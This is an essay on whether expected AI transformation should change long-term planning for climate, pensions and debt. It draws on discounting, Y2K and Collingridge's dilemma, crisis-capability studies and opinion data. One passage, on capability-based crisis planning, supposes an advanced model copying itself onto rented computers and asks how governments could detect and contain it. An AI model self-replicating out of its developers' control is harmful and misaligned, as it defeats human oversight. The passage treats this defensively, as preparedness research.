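If there is a chance *h* each year (the hazard rate) that AI makes a plan moot, a benefit *t* years away keeps (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup> of its weight. At a hazard rate of 3 per cent, a benefit 40 years away keeps 0.97<sup>40</sup>, or about 30 per cent, of its weight. This has almost the same effect as raising the discount rate by 3 percentage points.

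| Hazard rate per year | Weight left after 10 years | After 40 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 47% |
| 3% | 74% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 35% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

A rate of 3 per cent a year implies an even chance that AI makes the plan moot by about 2049. Erdil's median implies a higher rate, nearly 5 per cent a year, if full automation would make every plan moot.

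The Stern Review used a hazard rate of only 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the possibility of human extinction. Adding an allowance for people becoming richer gave a total discount rate of about 1.4 per cent, so £100 of climate damage a century away counted as about £25 today. With a hazard rate of 3 per cent, it would count as about £1.50. A planner who used the higher rate would have far less reason to cut emissions, even without disputing any of the climate science.

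British officials already use a higher rate than Stern's. The *Green Book*, the Treasury's guidance on judging public projects, has long included 1 per cent a year for events that destroy or radically change a project's benefits. Its 2003 edition mentioned technological advances that make a project obsolete. The Treasury already accepts the principle, so someone who believes in a hazard of 3 per cent is asking it to add 2 percentage points.

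The model uses the same hazard every year, which is unlikely to be right. If AI has not transformed society by 2050, the technology may have reached a limit, and the hazard after that would be lower. Suppose a planner finds two views equally believable: AI never makes the plan moot, or it does so with a hazard of 6 per cent a year. The average hazard is 3 per cent, but a benefit 40 years away keeps 54 per cent of its weight, compared with 30 per cent under a constant 3 per cent hazard. For a benefit 75 years away, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. Uncertainty about AI therefore strengthens the case for the most distant plans, because their benefits matter mainly if AI does not transform society.

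### What would survive a transformation

The model's greater problem is that it treats transformation like extinction. Stern's hazard rate covered the chance that nobody would be alive to benefit. People who survived a transformation would still need somewhere to live and a tolerable climate.

In 1830 Sweden planted 34,000 oaks on the island of Djurgården in Stockholm so that its navy could build warships. Oaks take more than a century to mature, and by then navies used steel. Some members of parliament had already doubted that ships would still be made of wood. The plan failed at its original purpose, but part of the island is now a nature reserve. By contrast, London still uses its Victorian sewers, even after the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

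A hypothetical sea wall shows how much difference this makes. Without any transformation, it would prevent £100 million of flood damage 40 years from now.

| State of the world in 40 years | Chance | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not transformed society | 30% | £100 million |
| The town is richer and has more to protect | 30% | £150 million |
| AI has provided a cheaper way to stop floods | 30% | £20 million |
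| Nobody is left | 10% | Nothing |

The expected benefit is £81 million. The simple hazard model would give only £30 million because it includes just the first row. The figures are invented, but a planner who uses a hazard rate should still include only the outcomes that make the plan useless. For a sea wall these are mostly extinction and permanent abandonment of the town, while for a scheme to train translators they might include AI only slightly better than today's.

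Vinge's answer to his own remark was to plan for a future without a singularity. There is a good argument for this. If two plans cost the same today and both would be useless after a singularity, its likelihood can't affect which is better, so the planner can compare them as if it won't happen. But the planner pays now whatever happens later, so the likelihood can affect whether either plan is worth doing. Suppose a project costs £20 million, its benefits are worth £50 million today, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will still matter. Its expected benefit is £15 million, which is less than its cost. If the benefits were worth £100 million, the expected benefit would be £30 million and the project would still be worth doing.

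Vinge joked that in 2040 elderly enthusiasts might wander around old people's homes asking where the singularity was. If it had not arrived by then, they would still need someone to have kept paying for those homes.

### Does it pay to wait?

Planners could accept that a slow-moving problem will still matter but postpone work on it until AI makes it cheaper to solve. That would be a gamble on how soon the technology arrives and what it can do.

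Waiting is especially risky with carbon dioxide, because a large share stays in the air for centuries. Suppose it costs £100 to avoid emitting a tonne now. In 20 years, removing that tonne from the air would cost £500 by present methods, or £50 if AI made removal cheap. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting saves money only if the chance of cheap removal is above about 71 per cent. If the chance that AI transforms society is 3 per cent each year, the chance that it does so within 20 years is 46 per cent. Even if the transformation always made removal cheap, the expected cost of waiting would be about £163 in present value. The tonne would also warm the planet for those 20 years, and removing it later could not bring back a species that had died out.

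AI might also prevent late action. A government facing mass unemployment or a war over AI might have no money for carbon removal, even if the technology were cheap.

Waiting is easier to defend for public debt, although a 20-year delay would roughly double the tightening Britain needs. Suppose AI has a 3 per cent chance each year of making the tightening unnecessary, and ministers can then cancel it. The table shows the expected harm from waiting 20 years, where acting at once equals 1, again at a 3 per cent discount rate.

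| How harm rises with the size of the tightening | No help from AI | 3% chance of help each year |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| With the square | 2.5 | 1.3 |

If a tightening twice as large does only twice the harm, the chance of help from AI is enough to make waiting the better choice. Economists more often assume that harm rises roughly with the square of the tightening's size, because the first tax rises and spending cuts tend to be the least damaging. On that assumption, waiting does about a third more harm than acting at once, even with a good chance of help from AI. Waiting would look worse still if lenders lost confidence before the 2050s.

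Precautions against losing control of AI are useless unless they are in place before control is lost. Delay makes pension reform more expensive, but it could remove the chance to prevent an AI catastrophe. This is the best reason to treat AI as more urgent, and it holds even if AI is no more harmful than the slower problems, provided that there is something useful to do now. A government that puts AI first can still work on the other problems, because pension reform and AI safety need different people and very different amounts of money.

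### Should individuals still save for retirement?

People who believe in a singularity disagree about whether to save for retirement. Fox (2011), in *Planning for the End of the Era*, traces the disagreement to different ideas of what a singularity is. Those who expect steadily accelerating progress may want to buy shares now, because the owners of machines will gain as wages fall. Others with the same expectation see no point in saving if everyone will soon be rich. Those who expect a complete break with the past think money may lose its meaning. At the time, employees of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making superintelligence safe, had no retirement savings plan.

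If the chance of a singularity is 3 per cent a year, a 35-year-old who plans to retire at 68 has about a 37 per cent chance of reaching that age before one happens. Saving money that turns out not to be needed means giving up some holidays and a better car, but someone who doesn't save could be poor for 20 years or more if the singularity hasn't come by 2060. Savings might also be useful much sooner than retirement if AI takes over the saver's job, and they would have to last longer if people live longer. Fox suggests hedging with a mixture of ordinary investments, shares in new technology, and donations to research that might make the outcome better for everyone.

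## Can planning for AI in advance do any good?

Treating AI as urgent makes sense only if there is something useful to do about it now. Governments already know what works for the slower problems. If 700,000 people reach pension age each year and each draws £12,000, raising the age by a year saves up to £8.4 billion a year, less any benefits for people who can't find work. Congress could close Social Security's 75-year gap by immediately raising the payroll tax from 12.4 per cent to about 16.8 per cent. A carbon price works even if ministers don't know which clean technology is best, because each company cuts emissions wherever that costs less than paying the carbon price.

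Nobody has a comparable list of remedies for AI, and an early plan may address the wrong problem. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so software companies built a deliberately weak version for foreign customers. Most of the restrictions had gone by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version and that attackers could exploit it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, also finds that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities went too far. However dangerous AI is, if ministers spend money on the wrong precaution, it will do less good than if they had spent it on flood defences.

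This is a strong objection, but a known remedy is worth less if politicians won't use it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, as saying that politicians know what to do, but not "how to get re-elected once we've done it". Congress, for example, has known how to fix Social Security for decades but hasn't done it.

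### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with planning for any new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, they depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, a city could easily have planned its streets to limit traffic, but few people foresaw the need. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions can't keep up with technological change.

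Collingridge still thought planning could help. He recommended choices that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove mistaken, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, many small power stations leave a country with more options than a few huge ones, although each unit of electricity may cost more. When the cost of correcting a mistake was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. A hospital that buys AI software for reading scans could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to manage without it.

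By Collingridge's standards, AI is flexible in some ways and not in others. Within hours, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. Collingridge counted large capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure among the signs of an inflexible technology, and AI data centres have both.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify everyone a technology would affect, or how to give those people real influence. Collingridge's dilemma is also too simple for AI, because AI's harms become visible at different times. Governments can already study AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, but they would have to prepare for a loss of control before anyone had seen one.

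### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer bug, which affected programs that stored years as two digits, is a good test of advance planning because governments and companies prepared for it on a huge scale. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that some errors appeared years early. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". From January 2000, such programs would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 0 − 65, or minus 65.

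Programmers adopted two-digit years in the 1950s and 1960s to save expensive computer memory, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. They expected companies to replace the programs long before 2000. Alan Greenspan, who later ran the US central bank, had written such programs himself and told Congress that he never imagined them lasting more than a few years. The arithmetic problem was easy to foresee, but the programmers misjudged how much the world would come to depend on their work, which fits the dilemma well. By the 1990s, a common estimate put the cost of repairs at a dollar per line of code.

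The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) to $500 billion. After a quiet New Year, people disagreed about whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small.

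There is good evidence that the fault was real. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to 31 December 1999, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had faults. That was a small share, but Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor. The repairs did not prevent every failure. In the Gulf Times, Thomas described a medical screening program that began making errors in January 2000, after which women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

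The economist John Quiggin nevertheless thinks that most of the money was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) argues that most organisations should have checked their few critical systems in advance and repaired ordinary programs only when they failed. Italy started late and did much less than the United States, many small businesses did almost nothing, and neither had serious trouble. Experts had also overestimated the danger from chips built into equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 they expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail, but tests a year later suggested 0.001 per cent. A British government report estimated that there were 7 billion such devices, which would mean 70,000 failures instead of at least 140 million.

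Defenders of the spending reply that countries that started late could copy American repairs and tools. The Senate committee also credited multinational companies, which made repairs at their foreign offices, and emergency plans that worked better than expected. Quiggin answers that if copying worked so well, Australia should have done the same. But a country can copy repairs only if another country has paid to develop them.

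Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear before the deadline. Consultants expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999 and the rest later, yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best forecast for 2000 was none. This is too confident, because even if the true expected number for 1999 was three, there was a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. On the consultants' split, the forecast for 2000 would then be between five and six.

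Few of the people judging the effort were neutral. Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's work on the problem, Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger since 1998, and the Senate committee was partly assessing its own success. A House panel also approved the federal spending, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that it probably wouldn't investigate whether any of the money had been wasted. Most plausibly, repairs to critical systems prevented serious failures, while many organisations spent too much on the rest. They had little reason to economise, because managers risked lawsuits if they did too little but almost nothing if they did too much. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, which is a fair defence of spending something but doesn't show that the amount was right.

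A forum post, *Y2K*, presents the repair effort as a successful example for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The comparison supports planning in general, but AI lacks the features that made this plan possible. An AI failure has no known date, so nobody can set a deadline or test systems by turning their clocks forward. There is also no agreed fault to fix. The astronomer Clifford Stoll recalls in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that the date problem was "easily described, easily understood", but the ways people might lose control of AI are harder to describe and understand. Waiting for a failure and then repairing it is also a poor strategy if the first failure could be irreversible.

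### Planning without a forecast

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep rules flexible enough to change as they learn, or study several possible futures early. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, does both. Its aim is to find a policy that works acceptably in many futures, even if another policy would be better in the most likely one. The main steps are:

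1. Decide what counts as success and list some candidate policies.
2. Describe many futures by varying whatever is uncertain.
3. Work out how each policy performs in each future.
4. Identify the conditions under which each policy fails.
5. Improve the policies and choose triggers, which are measurable signs that it is time to change course.

Suppose a country will owe £9 billion a year in pensions by 2050. In one future, AI helps little, and workers earn £60 billion while companies make £40 billion in profits. In a second, AI moves £20 billion from wages to profits that the country can tax. In a third, wages fall by the same amount, but the extra profits go to foreign companies that the country can't tax. Raising the pension age would reduce the bill to £7.5 billion. The table shows the shortfall under each policy.

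| Policy | AI changes little | More profits at home | More profits abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% tax on wages | None | £3 billion | £3 billion |
| Higher pension age and 12.5% tax on wages | None | £2.5 billion | £2.5 billion |
| 9% tax on all income | None | None | £1.8 billion |
| Higher pension age and 7.5% tax on all income, rising to 9% if taxable income falls below £90 billion | None | None | £0.3 billion |

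All four policies balance if AI changes little, so a planner who used only that forecast would see no difference between them. The first two fail whenever wages fall. The third fails only if profits go abroad, which suggests the trigger used in the fourth. The fourth comes close to balancing in every future, so ministers could support it whichever future they thought most likely.

The fourth policy still has weaknesses. If AI had taken many jobs, some older people would be unable to find work, and paying them benefits would use up part of the saving from a higher pension age. A later government might also refuse to raise the tax when the trigger was met. Real studies use computers to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures, but they can't test a future that nobody thought to include.

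### Preparing for many kinds of crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to emergencies. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely. If an advanced model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the computers' owner shut the model down. A government can check today whether it has these capabilities, without knowing whether or when such a crisis will happen.

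Britain's experience with Covid-19 illustrates the danger of preparing too narrowly. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues' method should make this kind of mistake less likely:

1. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
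2. They varied three features within each kind, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and collected 28 scenarios in total.
3. They listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use.
4. For each capability and scenario, they asked whether the capability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.
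5. They compared the capabilities under several rules, such as choosing those that help in the most scenarios without doing serious harm.

The team has so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of them in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start there before deciding how much risk to accept. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems in use. Coordination is often useful, but it may not be enough to stop a crisis.

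In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is only 28 per cent. Making one completely reliable raises that to 31 per cent. A government might therefore have to improve many capabilities before it gained much protection.

These results are preliminary because the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two people rating each one. The method identifies what a government needs, but not how much to spend or when. But some first steps are cheap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking in advance how officials would work with AI companies and foreign regulators.

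### What European experts expected

A good plan also needs people to carry it out. Ojanen and colleagues studied this with a policy Delphi, a survey of experts over several rounds that explores where they disagree and why, rather than seeking consensus as an ordinary Delphi does. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds in 2024. Most worked in universities, think tanks or European Union institutions.

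In the first round, 81 per cent thought AI would probably advance too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86 per cent found strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable, only 28 per cent thought them likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability. Juncker's remark suggests that pension reform has a similar gap, so the gap doesn't make AI a uniquely hopeless problem.

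Respondents in the second round considered what would keep European AI law useful as the technology changed. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first of the six options, and 84 per cent called it important. Schemes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision came last, even though the European Union has promoted them for this purpose. Eighty per cent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

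The panel was small, with only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second. Officials may also favour bigger budgets for regulators. Still, the preference for enforcement makes sense if nobody can predict the technology, because skilled staff can turn to a new danger faster than legislators can write a new law.

### What each proposal needs to know

Some of the current proposals for reducing AI risk require much more advance knowledge than others.

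| Proposal | What planners need to know first | What can remain uncertain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resilience | Which services people can't do without | Whether AI or something else causes a failure | Little protection against loss of control |
| Incident response | Who will lead and with what powers | When and where an incident will occur | Starts after something has gone wrong |
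| Outside testing | Which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them | When models will gain them | Can miss dangers that nobody tests for |
| Pacing development | How to measure progress and when to slow down | Which harm would come first | Needs rival companies and countries to comply |

General resilience is the safest choice for a government that doubts all forecasts. In countries that were late to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready, and these measures would have helped with many other failures. Power companies and hospitals can prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks in much the same way.

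Responding to AI incidents takes a little more knowledge. The European Union and California already require companies to report some serious AI incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that these laws rely on someone in government being able to trace the cause and contain the damage.

Outside testing works best with a commitment to act on the results. Some AI companies have promised specific safety measures if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Someone has to choose that level in advance and check whether a model has reached it, but doesn't have to predict when that will happen. Competition can weaken these promises. Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on its rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

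The most ambitious approach is pacing, which would slow down AI instead of trying to make governments faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI.

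In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow by roughly 45 to 75 per cent during the wait. The wait would therefore give testers a short but useful period to find problems, but it would be too short for a legislature to pass a law.

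On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring this ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

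Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also thought relying on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. So even companies that want to slow down disagree about how to measure AI progress.

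David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that would protect them from competition. This is a danger if the rules have high fixed costs. A £20 million safety assessment costs 2 per cent of the income of a company that earns £1 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns £50 million. The proposed wait would do nearly the opposite, because it would hold back the leading companies and give their rivals time to catch up. Governments could also limit incumbents' advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having an independent body decide how to measure capability.

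## Does concern about AI draw effort away from slower problems?

Governments can take some precautions against AI without giving up anything important. Other precautions need money, public support and ministers' time that could go to climate change or pensions instead. The evidence so far suggests that worrying about one problem rarely makes people worry less about another, but attention and ministers' time are harder to share. AI also directly worsens one of the slower problems, because data centres use a great deal of electricity.

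### The distraction argument

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. That was easier to believe before the heads of AI companies began asking for compulsory testing and a slower pace, though critics who accuse the companies of regulatory capture have a similar suspicion. The Oxford Internet Institute published a related argument the same year, that focusing on imagined risks does a disservice to the planet as well as to people.

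AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Like Cremer and Kemp, it doubts calculations that multiply speculative probabilities by huge numbers of future lives. It argues that the results seem to outweigh any harm to people alive now, so funders and officials move money and attention towards preventing extinction and away from harms that are hard to quantify, such as violations of rights.

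There is little evidence that concern about AI draws funding away from slower problems. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. At $4,000 a life, that would have paid for enough bednets to save about 84,000 people. But the figure doesn't show that any other cause lost funding, and little of the money would otherwise have gone to pension reform. Shulman and Thornley showed that not every case for AI safety depends on future lives.

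In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. NASA lost the *Challenger* and its crew of seven in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in cold weather. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI is 38,000 times higher, but the two figures are hardly comparable because the forecast covers most of a century and the aviation figure is per flight.

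This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore extinction risks, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them. Extreme warming passes the same test. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks that people who study near risks and people who study distant ones would waste less by working together. According to *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), the quarrel between the two groups could leave neither kind of risk under control.

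### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the distraction argument on 10,800 people in 2024. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

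Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was, or how much it would matter. The table shows how ratings changed among people who had read about existential risks.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

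The fall of 0.42 is the main sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The rise in the second row also became too weak to rely on. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or job losses. It can't show what happens after years of such coverage. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, so the study can't show how people would choose between them. It provides no evidence about climate or pensions either. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues, but their article doesn't report the answers.

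### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have hypothesized that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worry about a new threat displaces worry about older ones. Grist (2010) describes a study in which farmers in Argentina rated their worries about the weather, politics and the economy, and then saw a forecast of a rain shortage. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about political instability, although nothing in politics had changed.

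The 2008 recession seemed to have the same effect on a larger scale. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change fell to a low of 25 per cent in 2011 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). Kenny (2020, *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*) used an international survey and found that rising unemployment reduced the priority people gave to the environment.

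But when researchers questioned the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011, they found little sign that people hit harder by the recession had turned against climate policy. Belief in climate change seemed to follow signals from politicians instead. Both findings could be right. A recession can change the national debate even for people who keep their jobs, and a comparison between individuals would not show that effect.

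The pandemic was a better test because it arrived suddenly. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33 per cent for Covid-19.

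The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, too few to have caused that drop simply by adding to the number of tweets.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to Covid-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but found limited evidence that worry is. In an early version of the work, Sisco (2020) found that tweets about the economy and unemployment rose along with those about Covid-19. A new threat may therefore draw attention to problems that people connect with it. AI might draw attention to jobs and electricity prices, and perhaps to pensions if people start to ask who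 will pay for them.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, that worry about one threat increases worry about others.

There is little sign that concern about AI has displaced concern about climate change in the United States. Pew Research Center surveys show that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. In March 2026, 44 per cent worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record of 46 per cent. These national totals don't show whether the same people hold both worries.

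Total worry also varies from year to year. Averaged across all the issues in Gallup's annual survey, the share of Americans who worried a great deal was 38 per cent in 2020, 46 per cent in 2025 and 43 per cent in 2026, according to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026). Worry about Social Security fell by nine percentage points in the latest year, but worry did not rise significantly for any other issue on the list.

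### What voters put first

Large majorities of Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought progress was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to treat human control of AI as very or extremely important, and that most said the same about limiting environmental harm. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

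American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a survey of 32 countries, reports that Americans are more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about AI's effect on disinformation and jobs.

In all these questions, people could call several things important at once, and the results look very different when they have to choose. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Only 1 per cent named the environment, pollution or climate change, and 1 per cent named Medicare or care for the elderly. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities before the November elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

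AI also ranked low when senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 per cent included AI or data centres, compared with 93 per cent who included inflation and the cost of living. Staff can misjudge voters, and 71 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. But voters with that preference can still base their vote on food prices.

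AI and the slower problems seem to lose more effort to current problems than to each other. But a low-ranked issue isn't always politically weak, as British pensioners showed when they won back their winter fuel payments.

### Attention, ministers' time and money

A news programme has a fixed length, so a story about AI can replace one about flooding even if viewers are as worried about floods as before. But warnings that AI could cause human extinction may not hold attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

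Ministers' time is probably the tightest limit. In March 2017 the British government promised a policy paper on paying for the care of older people. It postponed the paper repeatedly while Brexit occupied ministers and officials, and never published it. An urgent problem can clearly delay work on a slow one, but there is no equally clear case involving AI. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and six weeks later he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Sunak defended the delay by citing the cost to households, and the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the reason. Different departments handle pensions, energy and AI, so they compete mainly for the attention of the prime minister and the Treasury, and for time in Parliament.

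AI safety budgets are too small to take much money from slower problems. Climate finance would fall by about 0.01 per cent if all the AI safety spending listed earlier came out of it. Displacement is more likely within a single organisation. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced that it would concentrate on advanced AI and do less on other problems. This displaced some other work, but the charity had already given climate change a fairly low priority and did not work on pensions.

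Governments have also moved research money, or tried to. For 2026 the Trump administration asked the US Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while protecting research on AI and quantum computing. Congress rejected most of the cut. The administration was hostile to climate research anyway, and it wanted to advance AI rather than make it safer. AI research can lose funding too. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for AI research, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside.

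### Electricity and care

Building AI conflicts with climate policy more directly than worrying about AI does. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres, which also do much work unrelated to AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total. It expected the resulting emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast. Even 500 million tonnes would be less than 2 per cent of the world's energy-related emissions.

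The Oxford Internet Institute said in 2023 that computing emits more than aviation, but such comparisons include phones, laptops and networks. Data centres alone emit about a fifth as much carbon dioxide as aircraft. The institute also put the water use of a medium-sized data centre at 360,000 gallons a day, which can strain the water supply in a dry area even if the national total is small.

The effects are much larger in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024. Data centres can also make it harder for companies to meet their emissions targets. Google's emissions were 48 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2019, mainly because of data centres and its suppliers. More Americans think data centres harm the environment and raise household energy costs than think they help, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly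 wary of AI*.

AI could more than offset this damage, according to the International Energy Agency's estimates, and it may also speed up energy research. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained an AI system to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor. That was a useful advance, but it did not make fusion power affordable. Loi and colleagues reasonably ask what will happen if AI doesn't deliver fusion in time. Governments can avoid relying on that by requiring new clean power to be built for new data centres, which would also help the grid if AI demand later fell.

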